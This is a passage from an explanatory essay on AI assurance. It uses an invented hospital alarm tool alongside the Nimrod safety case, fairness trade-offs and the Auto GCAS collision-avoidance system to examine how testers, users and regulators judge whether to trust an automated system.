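The hospital can try this with its trial of 10,000 patients, of whom 500 deteriorated. The tool raised 2,000 alarms, of which 400 were correct. Suppose the testers also sort the alarms by cause. A single abnormal reading set off 900 of them, of which 45 were correct. Two or more abnormal readings set off the other 1,100, of which 355 were correct.

| Group | Claim | Evidence from the trial | What else the argument needs |
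|---|---|---|---|
| Testers | The tool raises an alarm for at least 75% of patients who deteriorate | 400 of 500, with a 95% range of 76 to 84% | Reasons to think that future patients will resemble those in the trial |
| Users | Nurses should doubt an alarm that rests on a single reading | 5% of these alarms were correct, against 32% of the others | A display that shows which readings set off the alarm |
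| Compliance staff | The instructions for use state the tool's accuracy correctly | Recall of 80% and precision of 20% | A signed, dated test report for the version on sale |

The nurses don't need to read the assurance case. Their version could be one line on the alarm screen, since ISO/IEC/IEEE says a case's limitations should show up in things like training and aids for operators. They also don't need a 95% range to learn that one kind of alarm is right about one time in 20 and the other about one time in three. The compliance staff need the same figures as the testers, but these are of little use to them without the signature, date and version number.

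Comparing the three arguments also reveals a conflict. In the trial, 5% of all patients deteriorated, so a nurse learns nothing from an alarm based on a single reading that she couldn't have guessed from the average. Nurses would be right to give these alarms no special weight. But if they ignored all of them, they would respond to alarms for at most 355 of the 500 patients, or 71%, which is below the testers' pass mark. The testers' claim would still be true, because it is about alarms, not responses.

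If the vendor switched off these 900 alarms, the nurses would have 855 fewer false alarms. They would also lose 45 correct ones, but 900 random alarms would be expected to catch as many. The tool would then miss its pass mark for recall, so the vendor has a reason to keep 900 useless alarms. The hospital should change that pass mark or add one for precision. Neither the testers nor the nurses would probably notice this problem from their own argument alone.

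### Evidence that doesn't transfer

Some evidence is relevant to only one of these claims. If observers find that staff act on 60% of correct alarms, that helps to show whether the nurses and the tool work well together, but not what the tool's detection rate is or whether the instructions are accurate. The finding is also specific to the nurses and wards observed. A vendor can show one hospital's trial results to another, with some caution, but it can't promise that the second hospital's nurses will behave like the first's.

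Compliance staff can accept a working event log on the day the vendor installs it, before it contains any information about how well the tool performs. After a few months, testers could use the log to look for changes in the number of alarms. They still couldn't calculate the detection rate unless someone matched the log against patients' records, because the log doesn't include patients for whom the tool raised no alarm.

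Nor can a test result replace the signature of the person who accepted the remaining risk, or the other way round.

Sharing evidence makes the groups' approvals less independent. If the trial used a poor definition of deterioration, the testers' detection rate, the nurses' advice and the accuracy statement would all be wrong. Three approvals based on one trial are therefore closer to one check than to three. The hospital should spend some of the money it saves by sharing evidence on a second source, such as a small trial on a different ward run by people who had no part in the first.

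### A shared scorecard

A scorecard is shorter than an assurance case and might suit all three groups better. *The Trust Calibration Maturity Model* (Steinmetz, Naugle and colleagues, 2025) presents one developed at Virginia Tech and two American nuclear weapons laboratories, Sandia and Los Alamos. An expert on the system scores it from 1 (not addressed) to 4 (comprehensive) on five dimensions. The score applies to one task and one kind of user. A system reaches a level only if it meets every requirement at that level.

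They demonstrate it on two systems. One is ChatGPT, running the older GPT-4 model, which answers questions about nuclear science for an analyst who checks whether countries comply with non-proliferation agreements. The other is a set of PhaseNet models, which pick out earthquake waves in data from ground sensors for an analyst in Italy.

| Dimension | Part of what level 3 requires | ChatGPT | PhaseNet |
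|---|---|---|---|
| Performance characterisation | Systematic tests on the task itself, with a measure of uncertainty | 2 | 3 |
| Bias and robustness | Measurements of several kinds of bias and robustness, and advice on where not to use the system | 2 | 1 |
| Transparency | Users have a roughly correct idea of how the system works | 1 | 2 |
| Safety and security | Tested protection against misuse, and inputs that only trusted parties can see | 2 | 1 |
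| Usability | Proper usability tests, and full training and documentation | 3 | 1 |

The reasons behind the scores are more useful than the scores themselves. ChatGPT ranked well on general science questions, but Steinmetz and colleagues found only one public set of nuclear science questions, with 100 items. ChatGPT scored 1 for transparency because outsiders can't inspect the model's internal workings. PhaseNet had a known recall of 0.80 ± 0.05 on the Italian data, but using it took programming skills. Steinmetz and colleagues sensibly don't add up the scores. A total would put ChatGPT ahead by 10 to 8, but the two models do different jobs.

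The first dimension rates how well people know a system's performance, not how good that performance is. A nurse who saw "performance: 3 out of 4" on a poster could easily mistake a poor tool for a good one.

Scores can also depend on what the expert counts as part of the system. PhaseNet gets a 1 for usability, but Steinmetz and colleagues write that it could get a 2 if people used it through an existing software toolkit. They acknowledge that some of the criteria are subjective.

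The model's stated purpose is to help users trust a system as much as it deserves, but the paper doesn't report any test of whether it does. Steinmetz and colleagues have found it "tremendously useful" in conversations, which is encouraging, but they designed it. Researchers could test it fairly easily by having some analysts work with the scorecard and others without it, then comparing how appropriately the two groups relied on the system. Until then, the scorecard is best seen as an agenda for a meeting between developers and users. It can't replace the testers' error rates or the compliance staff's records, because it reduces both to a number from 1 to 4.

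### The Nimrod safety case

The main objection to assurance cases is that people write them to confirm a decision they have already made. The best-known example is the safety case that concluded the Nimrod, a British reconnaissance aircraft, was safe. On 2 September 2006, a Nimrod caught fire in mid-air over Afghanistan after fuel leaked onto a hot pipe, and all 14 people on board died.

Charles Haddon-Cave, a lawyer and later a judge, led the official inquiry, the Nimrod Review, which reported in 2009. Haddon-Cave recounts in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (2017) that the manufacturer took four years to write the safety case and charged several hundred thousand pounds. The people who flew and maintained the aircraft had no part in it, and few knew it existed. Officials signed it off at a PowerPoint session. About 40% of the risks in it had not been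 properly dealt with, including the one that destroyed the aircraft.

According to the Review, as quoted in Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review*, the people involved mostly assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years, and writing the safety case became a "tick-box" exercise. The flying record was real evidence, but weak evidence about a rare fire, for the same reason that a few thousand clean trials can't rule out a failure rate of one in a million. Some of it also came from years when the aircraft were newer and flew less demanding missions.

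Haddon-Cave found similar faults in military safety cases generally. Consultants made the documents long to justify their invoices and to create what he calls a "thud factor". In many of them, trivial hazards got as much attention as catastrophic ones. Auditors checked whether people had followed the process, but not whether the argument was sound. Lord Cullen's inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove rail crash had heard much the same about railway safety cases several years earlier.

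The structure of an assurance case may even encourage the problem. If the box at the top of the diagram contains "the system is safe", the people filling in the rest look for evidence to support it. Haddon-Cave warns that such a diagram can become a self-fulfilling prophecy. Following the international ISO/IEC/IEEE standard wouldn't prevent this, because it covers the structure of a case and places no requirements on the quality of its contents. By the standard's definition, an argument with a false conclusion isn't sound, so the Nimrod's safety case wasn't a proper assurance case. But nobody could have used that definition to spot the problem without already knowing that the aircraft was dangerous.

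The same thing could happen with AI. If a hospital buys a tool and announces it before asking for an assurance case, whoever writes the case will know what conclusion they have to reach.

### Can better cases avoid this?

Haddon-Cave calls safety cases "invaluable" and wanted to keep them. But he wanted the armed forces to write short ones themselves, with a major role for the people who operate and maintain the equipment. He also wanted to rename them "risk cases", so that their writers would aim to manage risks rather than prove safety.

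The Department of Defense's defeaters work in a similar way. If the Nimrod safety case had been required to address the question "what happens if fuel reaches the hot pipe?", it would have had to explain why the bay had no system for putting out a fire. But people who want a case to succeed can choose defeaters that are easy to answer. The hospital could reduce this risk by asking the nurses who most dislike the tool to write the defeaters.

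To be an effective safeguard, an independent reviewer needs the skill to find the weak points in a safety case and the power to stop approval. According to the extract in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *The Nimrod Review*, the manufacturer, BAE Systems, and a Ministry of Defence team wrote the Nimrod's safety case, with the defence company QinetiQ as independent adviser. The case failed despite QinetiQ's involvement. Tim Kelly, a safety researcher whom Haddon-Cave cites, complains that organisations often have somebody who can build a safety case but nobody who can challenge it.

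Some British regulators now teach these lessons. The Military Aviation Authority's *MASSC*, a manual on aircraft safety cases, has a chapter on pitfalls that draws on the Nimrod safety case. The nuclear regulator, ONR, includes the shortcomings of that safety case in its guide for inspectors.

A case also goes out of date. ISO/IEC/IEEE's standard calls for revisions when a system's design, surroundings or use changes. All three changed for the Nimrod over 30 years, as engineers modified it, it aged and the air force flew it more. Fuel leaks in the 1970s and 1980s should have prompted questions, but people came to see them as normal. The hospital could decide in advance to reopen the alarm tool's case after every software update, before any new ward starts using the tool, and whenever a patient dies without an alarm. With weekly updates this would be a lot of work, and somebody would be tempted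 to change the date without reviewing the case.

These remedies are plausible, but there is little proof that they work. *Safety Cases* (2020) was still asking how researchers could find out whether, and when, safety cases meet the needs they are supposed to. The argument for using safety cases rests mainly on the judgement of experienced people such as Haddon-Cave. Their judgement deserves some weight, especially since Haddon-Cave had seen how badly safety cases can go wrong.

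### Who would check the hospital's case?

A hospital with no AI specialists might pay an outside firm to check its assurance case. Haddon-Cave criticised a slightly different kind of outsourcing, in which consultants write the case, but outside checking has some of the same risks if the reviewers never visit a ward.

*Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025), from the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), counts 524 companies in Britain's AI assurance market, which contributed about £1.01 billion to the economy in 2024. Independent third-party firms are a fairly small part of that market. DSIT thinks it could reach £18.8 billion by 2035, almost nineteen times the 2024 figure, if the barriers to AI adoption fall. Such forecasts are very uncertain. BCS's *Government launches new consortium to build trust in AI* repeats this one but also quotes an industry representative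 who expects the market to grow six-fold.

The roadmap describes four problems, which techUK, a trade association for technology companies, summarises in *Department for Science, Technology and Innovation Launches Trusted third-party AI Assurance roadmap* (2025).

- **Quality.** Buyers can't easily tell a good assurance firm from a bad one. The national accreditation body hasn't accredited the existing certifications for AI assurance, according to Burges Salmon's *Trusted third party AI assurance DSIT roadmap*.
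- **Skills.** Firms struggle to find people who understand machine learning as well as law, ethics and standards. They mostly have to train auditors themselves.
- **Access to information.** Developers may refuse to share details because of commercial secrecy or security, or because they don't realise that their system is risky.
- **Innovation.** New kinds of AI need new tests, and assurance firms have weak incentives to invest in them.

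Lack of access is the most serious problem for a shared body of evidence. Even a highly skilled reviewer can't answer the defeater about the hospital's trial without seeing which records the vendor used for training, and the claims of all three groups depend on that answer.

The government decided against certifying assurance firms for now. According to the law firm Wiggin (2025), it considers the market too young for general requirements. It chose to build a profession first, and in June 2026 launched a consortium under BCS, the professional body for computing. The members include the national standards and accreditation bodies and the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research institute. In an initial one-year term, they are to write a voluntary code of ethics and a skills framework, and map what information assurance firms need from developers.

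The National Physical Laboratory, which maintains Britain's measurement standards, is also setting up a Centre for AI Measurement. A contract notice from Find a Tender (2026) values the work at £10.5 million before tax. The government's whole fund for new assurance methods is £11 million, according to OECD's *UK AI Assurance Innovation Fund* (2026), so it isn't clear how much will be left for other applicants.

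A year after the roadmap, techUK's *One year on* (2026) reported that work on the code, the skills framework and access to information was under way. Investors, insurers and buyers were asking for more assurance, but the sector still had no agreed skills framework and no professional body to uphold standards. A hospital that hires a firm today therefore has to judge the firm's competence itself. It could start by asking what the firm would need to see from the vendor, and what the firm would do if the vendor refused.

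## Can one system satisfy all three groups at once?

One system can often meet the minimum standards of testers, users and compliance staff. It can seldom rank first on all three groups' measures, because some design choices improve one measure and worsen another.

Suppose the invented hospital's testers still want to be 95% confident that the alarm tool catches at least 75% of deteriorating patients. The nurses will accept the tool only if at least a quarter of its alarms are correct. The compliance staff want an event log and a way to dismiss alarms, and the vendor has now supplied both. The remaining choice is how sensitive to make the tool.

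| Setting | Correct alarms | False alarms | Recall | Precision | Who accepts it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive | 400 | 1,600 | 80% | 20% | Testers and compliance staff |
| Middle | 395 | 1,105 | 79% | 26% | All three groups |
| Strict | 350 | 700 | 70% | 33% | Users and compliance staff |

The middle setting satisfies all three groups, although one other setting has higher recall and another has higher precision. If the testers insisted on the highest recall and the nurses on the highest precision, no setting would satisfy both. The log works equally well at every setting, so it doesn't create a conflict. A small change in one group's requirement can also prevent agreement. If the nurses wanted 30% of alarms to be correct, they would accept only the strict setting, which the testers would reject.

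Three conflicts come up often enough to examine separately: over explanations, fairness and human oversight.

### Explanations for auditors and for users

An auditor investigating a missed patient may want to see every reading the tool used, how it weighed them and what the nurse did next. That much detail gives a nurse more to read at 3 a.m. and may not help with deciding whether to go to the bedside. Razin and Alexander cite research in which explanations confused operators and added to their workload, and inaccurate explanations made people rely on a system too much. Many users trust a system because it offers an explanation, without examining the explanation critically, so even a sham one can reassure them.

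Longer explanations may be worse. *Neither Replacement nor Panacea* (2026), a study of decision support in industry, cites earlier work that linked more elaborate explanations to stronger over-reliance.

Expertise offers only some protection against wrong AI answers. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) compared tutors with online crowd workers on decisions about tutoring. When the AI gave a wrong answer without an explanation, the tutors were also wrong 66% of the time and the crowd workers 76%. When the AI gave written reasoning, the researchers found no significant difference between the groups. A hospital shouldn't assume that its senior nurses will notice when a fluent explanation is wrong, although this result doesn't prove that the reasoning cancelled out the tutors' advantage.

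According to research cited in *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026), explanations stop people from accepting wrong advice only when they make checking it easier or more worthwhile than trusting it. *First Impressions* (2026) cites a study of diabetes prediction in which explanations combined with guided reflection reduced over-reliance and made decisions more accurate. But reflection takes time, which staff on a hospital ward at night may not have.

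Giving auditors and nurses different screens can remove most of this conflict. Razin and Alexander think operators need to know what a system is for and when to expect it to act, more than how it works inside. The nurse's screen could show "breathing rate 28, oxygen 90%", which she can check at the bedside, while the auditor gets the full log. Both views should come from the same record, or the auditor might approve an explanation that no nurse saw.

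Separate screens don't help when the auditor wants information that only the nurse has. In the earlier example, staff ignored 1,360 of the tool's 2,000 alarms before the campaign for more trust. If they took a minute to write a reason for each one, they would spend about 23 hours typing, and many would probably type the same two words every time. The hospital could ask for reasons in a random tenth of cases. That would reveal common reasons for ignoring alarms, but an investigator looking into a particular death would usually find no reason recorded.

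### Fairness criteria that can't all hold

Suppose the hospital compares 1,000 older patients with 1,000 younger ones. Older patients deteriorate four times as often, but the tool detects deterioration equally well in both groups.

| | Older patients | Younger patients |
|---|---|---|
| Patients who deteriorate | 200 | 50 |
| Correct alarms | 160 | 40 |
| False alarms | 80 | 95 |
| Recall | 80% | 80% |
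| False positive rate | 10% | 10% |
| Precision | 67% | 30% |
| Share of all patients flagged | 24% | 13.5% |

A tester who compares error rates would call the tool fair. A nurse might disagree, because alarms are right two times in three for older patients but only three times in ten for younger ones. A compliance officer who applied the four-fifths rule to the share of patients flagged would get a ratio of 0.56, below the rule's threshold of 0.8.

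The vendor can't fix this by trying harder to please all three. The measures are tied together by

$$\text{false positive rate} = \frac{b}{1-b} \times \frac{1-\text{precision}}{\text{precision}} \times \text{recall}$$

where $b$ is the base rate, the share of a group that deteriorates. If two groups have different base rates but the same recall and precision, their false positive rates have to differ. To reach 67% precision for younger patients without losing recall, the tool could raise only 20 false alarms for them, a rate of 2.1% against 10% for older patients. The exceptions are groups with equal base rates and a tool that raises no false alarms at all.

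Alexandra Chouldechova derived this relationship in 2016, and Jon Kleinberg and colleagues proved a similar result for risk scores in the same year. Both were responding to a dispute over COMPAS, software that American courts use to predict whether defendants will reoffend. ProPublica had shown that Black defendants who didn't reoffend were about twice as likely as white ones to have been labelled higher-risk. The vendor replied that a high score meant roughly the same chance of reoffending for both groups. Both claims could be true because the two groups had different recorded reoffending rates.

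No screen design removes this conflict, but minimum standards can make it manageable. If the hospital requires at least 75% recall and 25% precision for each group, the tool passes for both. A more accurate tool would also narrow the gap in precision. With a false positive rate of 1%, precision would be 95% for older patients and 81% for younger ones. Somebody still has to decide which inequality matters most. For an alarm that sends a nurse to a bedside, equal recall seems the best choice, since a missed patient usually suffers more than one visited unnecessarily. A false positive is much more serious when the software helps to keep people in jail.

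### Watching a system that rarely fails

The EU's human oversight duty is of little use unless somebody notices when a system fails. People are bad at this when a system nearly always works. In a 1993 experiment by Raja Parasuraman and colleagues, participants did several simulated flying tasks at once while automation monitored the engines. They noticed about a third of the automation's failures when its reliability stayed constant, and about four-fifths when its reliability varied.

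People can also lose the skill to take over from an automated system. In November 2026, an American committee on the safety of private and other non-airline flying warned that relying too much on autopilots and losing hand-flying skills can contribute to fatal crashes (Walsh, *GA Safety Group Highlights Automation Risks in CFIT Accidents*, 2026).

*From Reliability to Fit* repeats an argument by John Zerilli and colleagues that AI is often most dangerous when it is most reliable, because people stop paying attention. This can happen, but only if attention falls a long way. If a system makes an error in 1 of every 100 outputs and its users catch 95% of the errors, five errors get through in every 10,000 outputs. If a more reliable system makes an error in 1 of every 1,000 outputs and its users catch only 20% of them, eight get through. But if the first system's users caught 80% of its errors,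 20 would get through, and the more reliable system would be much safer.

Design can remove part of the conflict. Planted errors keep people alert and show whether they are checking. The hospital can also give staff tasks they are better at, such as reviewing a sample of cases every week and switching the tool off if the results are getting worse. This is probably better oversight than making a nurse confirm every output, but it comes too late for the patient whose case revealed the problem, so it is a poor safeguard for irreversible decisions.

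Another solution is to swap the roles, so that the person does the job and the machine watches for the rare disaster. American fighter jets have a system that works this way.

### Automatic ground collision avoidance

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto GCAS, takes control of a fighter jet that is about to hit the ground. Pilots sometimes crash undamaged aircraft because they lose consciousness in a hard turn or can't tell which way is up. Lockheed Martin developed the system with the Air Force and NASA, and its web page *Auto GCAS* attributes 75% of F-16 pilot deaths to such crashes.

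Niedober, Ho and colleagues (2014), in *Influence of Cultural, Organizational and Automation Factors on Human-Automation Trust*, describe how it works:

1. The system locates the aircraft on a digital map of the terrain.
2. It predicts the aircraft's path and compares it with the ground ahead.
3. If a crash is imminent, it rolls the wings level and pulls up at 5g, five times the force of gravity.
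4. It returns control to the pilot as soon as the danger has passed.

The system has three requirements, and their order is surprising. Shapiro, in *Point of Recovery*, an Air Force magazine article, lists them by priority:

1. **Do no harm.** The system must not put the aircraft out of control, exceed the aircraft's or the pilot's limits, or create a new danger.
2. **Do not interfere.** Pilots must be able to fly low, use their weapons and fly in close formation without unnecessary interruptions.
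3. **Prevent collisions.**

It makes sense to rank preventing collisions last, even though it is the system's whole purpose, because pilots can switch the system off. A system that pulled up earlier would have more room for error, but it would also interrupt pilots who knew what they were doing. Pilots had already turned off earlier warning systems for that reason. The designers therefore gave up some collision prevention so that pilots would leave the system on, and expected it to prevent about 98% of such crashes.

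The engineers also measured what counts as interference. Test pilots flew towards terrain, pulled up when they reached the limit of their comfort, and rated their anxiety. From this the engineers worked out that pilots would accept a recovery that began no more than 1.5 seconds before the last possible moment. But an alert pilot needs at least 2 seconds to respond properly to a warning, so any warning early enough to work would come too early for the pilots' liking. The system therefore had to act without asking, and requiring human approval for every recovery would have made it useless. Pilots can still override it, which is a kind of oversight that doesn't depend on constant attention.

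### How pilots came to accept it

Pilots fiercely resisted the system at first, according to ASASI's *Distrust of Automation* (2021), a set of slides on a site for air safety investigators. *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System* (2015), by Lyons, Ho and colleagues, reports interviews with 15 test pilots about what had changed their minds. The biggest reason was that the system avoided false alarms. They also trusted it because they had seen it work, because it used the same manoeuvre that pilots learn in training, and because two arrows on their display moved together as a recovery approached.

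The engineers understood the pilots well. When Niedober and colleagues surveyed 15 engineers, 80% were comfortable with a system that does the whole job and then tells the human what it did. In a related study of the test pilots, 65% chose the same level of automation. On average, the engineers trusted the system slightly less than they thought its abilities deserved, which is a reasonable bias for people responsible for a test pilot's life.

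Test pilots who help to develop a system may like it more than other pilots do. Ho, Sadler and colleagues (2017), in *A Longitudinal Field Study of Auto-GCAS Acceptance and Trust*, therefore interviewed Air Force F-16 pilots during the first year of a field study. These pilots also generally trusted Auto-GCAS appropriately. They kept a healthy scepticism, and news that the system had saved lives influenced their opinions. *Examination of Factors Related to Pilot Acceptance Behaviors* (2019) surveyed 142 operational F-16 pilots and found that those who considered the system more useful also used it more.

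According to Shapiro, the testers had flown 103 flights by 2010, with 1,670 automatic recoveries and no failures. If the recoveries were independent and resembled real emergencies, the clean-trials formula puts the failure rate below about 1 in 560 with 95% confidence.

The officials who had to approve and pay for the system needed a different argument. Development began in the 1980s and nearly stopped for lack of money in the 1990s. In 2003 the secretary of defense ordered the armed services to halve their accidents. An official study then found that ground warning systems hadn't reduced this kind of crash, and that fighters could meet the target only with Auto GCAS. Pete Mapes, a pilot and physician who reviewed the evidence, estimated that each dollar spent would save $65 worth of aircraft. All three groups reached the same answer, but the system didn't enter service until 2014, about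 30 years after research began.

### The record of saves

Lockheed Martin credits the system with saving 13 pilots and 12 F-16s. NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026) reports that the head of the company's Israeli business gave the same figures in December 2026, and that Israel will install the system on its own F-16s. Shapiro describes a student who lost consciousness in a turn of more than 8g and fell from over three miles up to below 4,400 feet. His instructor was shouting at him over the radio to recover when the aircraft rolled upright and climbed, less than four seconds before it would have hit the ground.

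The individual saves are persuasive because an unconscious pilot plainly didn't pull up by himself. The total is harder to interpret. The manufacturer reports it without the hours flown or any crashes the system failed to prevent, so it can't be used to calculate a success rate. Mapes had rejected an earlier study of these accidents partly because it also lacked denominators.

Two F-16 crashes show the limits of this protection. In 2020, a disoriented pilot died in Michigan in an F-16 without Auto GCAS. Its ground warning function relied on a radar under the aircraft that couldn't measure height at the aircraft's extreme angles, according to the *United States Air Force Aircraft Accident Investigation Board Report* (2021). In the other crash, in South Korea, a partial electrical failure just after takeoff disabled both Auto GCAS and the navigation system, Air & Space Forces Magazine reported.

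### What general-purpose models lack

Auto GCAS has one narrow job, and everyone agrees on what success looks like. It rarely acts, so it has few chances to annoy anyone. Its benefit is easy to see because pilots can watch cockpit video of a colleague whose life it saved. The pilot who puts up with the system is also the person it protects, whereas in some of the earlier cases civilians or patients bear the risk.

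General-purpose models and agents have few of these advantages. They have no single job to test. An agent that answers email, writes software and books travel acts all day, so even a small rate of unwelcome actions can add up to several a week. Its benefits may be large but spread over many small tasks, and its mistakes can stay hidden for months. Even the outcome may not show whether it did well. *From Reliability to Fit* points out that a military plan may fail despite being the best one available, or succeed despite bad reasoning.

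Engineers can still copy the approach for parts of an agent. A separate safeguard could block any command that would delete patient records without a backup. It would rarely act, and staff would see the benefit the first time it prevented a loss of records. Its designers could measure how often it can block a command by mistake before programmers look for a way around it. Even if all three groups agreed about the safeguard, they might still disagree about the agent, but the agent's worst mistakes would be less likely.

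### When trust means less checking

A system that satisfies everyone gives people a reason to stop checking it. In *Trust or Check?*, Bashir, Song and colleagues (2026) use game theory to work out how developers might respond. They define trust as checking less often, which makes it a behavior rather than an attitude.

A user and a developer interact for ten rounds. The developer makes either a safe system, which costs extra, or an unsafe one, which brings a penalty. Some users always adopt the system and never check it, and some never adopt it. Others pay to check every round and stop using the system if it is unsafe. More trusting users check every round until they have seen three safe rounds in a row, then check only a quarter of the time. Distrustful users give up on the system after three unsafe rounds but occasionally check it again. Over time, users and developers copy the strategies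 with the highest payoffs.

In one of the scenarios, a developer gains 4 points whenever a user adopts its system, safety costs 0.5 and the penalty for an unsafe system is 0.1. These are the developer's average points per round:

| Type of user | Safe system | Unsafe system |
|---|---|---|
| Adopts without checking | 3.5 | 3.9 |
| Checks, and leaves if the system is unsafe | 3.5 | 0.39 |

If no user checks, unsafe development pays better. If a share $s$ of users check and the rest adopt without checking, an unsafe developer earns $3.9 - 3.51s$. Safe development pays better once $s$ exceeds about 11%, so a small minority of checkers can protect everyone else.

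When developers behave well, all users benefit equally, but only the minority who check bear the cost of checking. Each user is therefore tempted to leave the checking to others, and if enough of them do, unsafe development becomes profitable again. In the simulations, developers settled on safe systems when the cost of checking was low. When a check cost 0.5, safety rose and collapsed in cycles. At a cost of 1, users mostly stopped checking, developers took advantage, and users then abandoned the technology.

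Bashir and colleagues find three stable outcomes: people reject unsafe systems, widely use unsafe ones, or widely use safe ones. The last is stable when the penalty for unsafe systems is larger than the cost of safety, because developers then prefer to make safe systems even if no user checks. Full trust is therefore harmless in the model, which charges the penalty in every round in which somebody uses an unsafe system, as if the regulator always found out. In practice, somebody would still have to check, even if the penalty were large. If the penalty were 2 points and the cost of safety 0.5, but the regulator discovered only one unsafe round in five, the expected penalty would be 0.4, and developers would do better by making unsafe systems.

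The model is a set of assumptions, not evidence about real companies. It treats all users as equally able to check and represents regulators with a single number. It also assumes that a check shows whether a system is safe, which tests of frontier models don't reliably do. The main lesson probably holds without these simplifications, because it requires only that checking takes resources and that its benefits are shared. Event logs, published test results and outside audits make checking easier, so they can help users even if most users never read them.

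### Why approval expires

An approval applies to a particular model, with particular users, under particular rules. Any of these can change without the others. Razin and Alexander therefore want testers to assess trust and trustworthiness continuously.

A new model may need new tests even when its purpose is the same. Auto GCAS moved to the F-35 in 2019, according to the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*. The trade magazine Aviation Week reports that the US Navy will install it on two more types of aircraft. The engineers found that the 1.5-second limit applies to all aircraft, because it reflects how pilots judge danger. But the recovery manoeuvre depends on how each aircraft flies, so they can't simply reuse the F-16's test results for the manoeuvre.

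The same users can behave differently once they have a system. The designers of Auto GCAS assumed that pilots would fly as they had before. Lyons and colleagues worried that pilots might use the arrows on the display to fly closer to the ground, and Ho and colleagues later found that the arrows could change how pilots fly. If pilots take more risks because the system is there, its past record will overstate how safe they are. Nurses could also take more risks by skipping rounds when the alarm tool is silent.

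New rules can end an approval even if the system and its users don't change. The hospital's compliance staff will have to review the alarm tool again by August 2028, when the AI Act's high-risk duties start to apply to medical devices.
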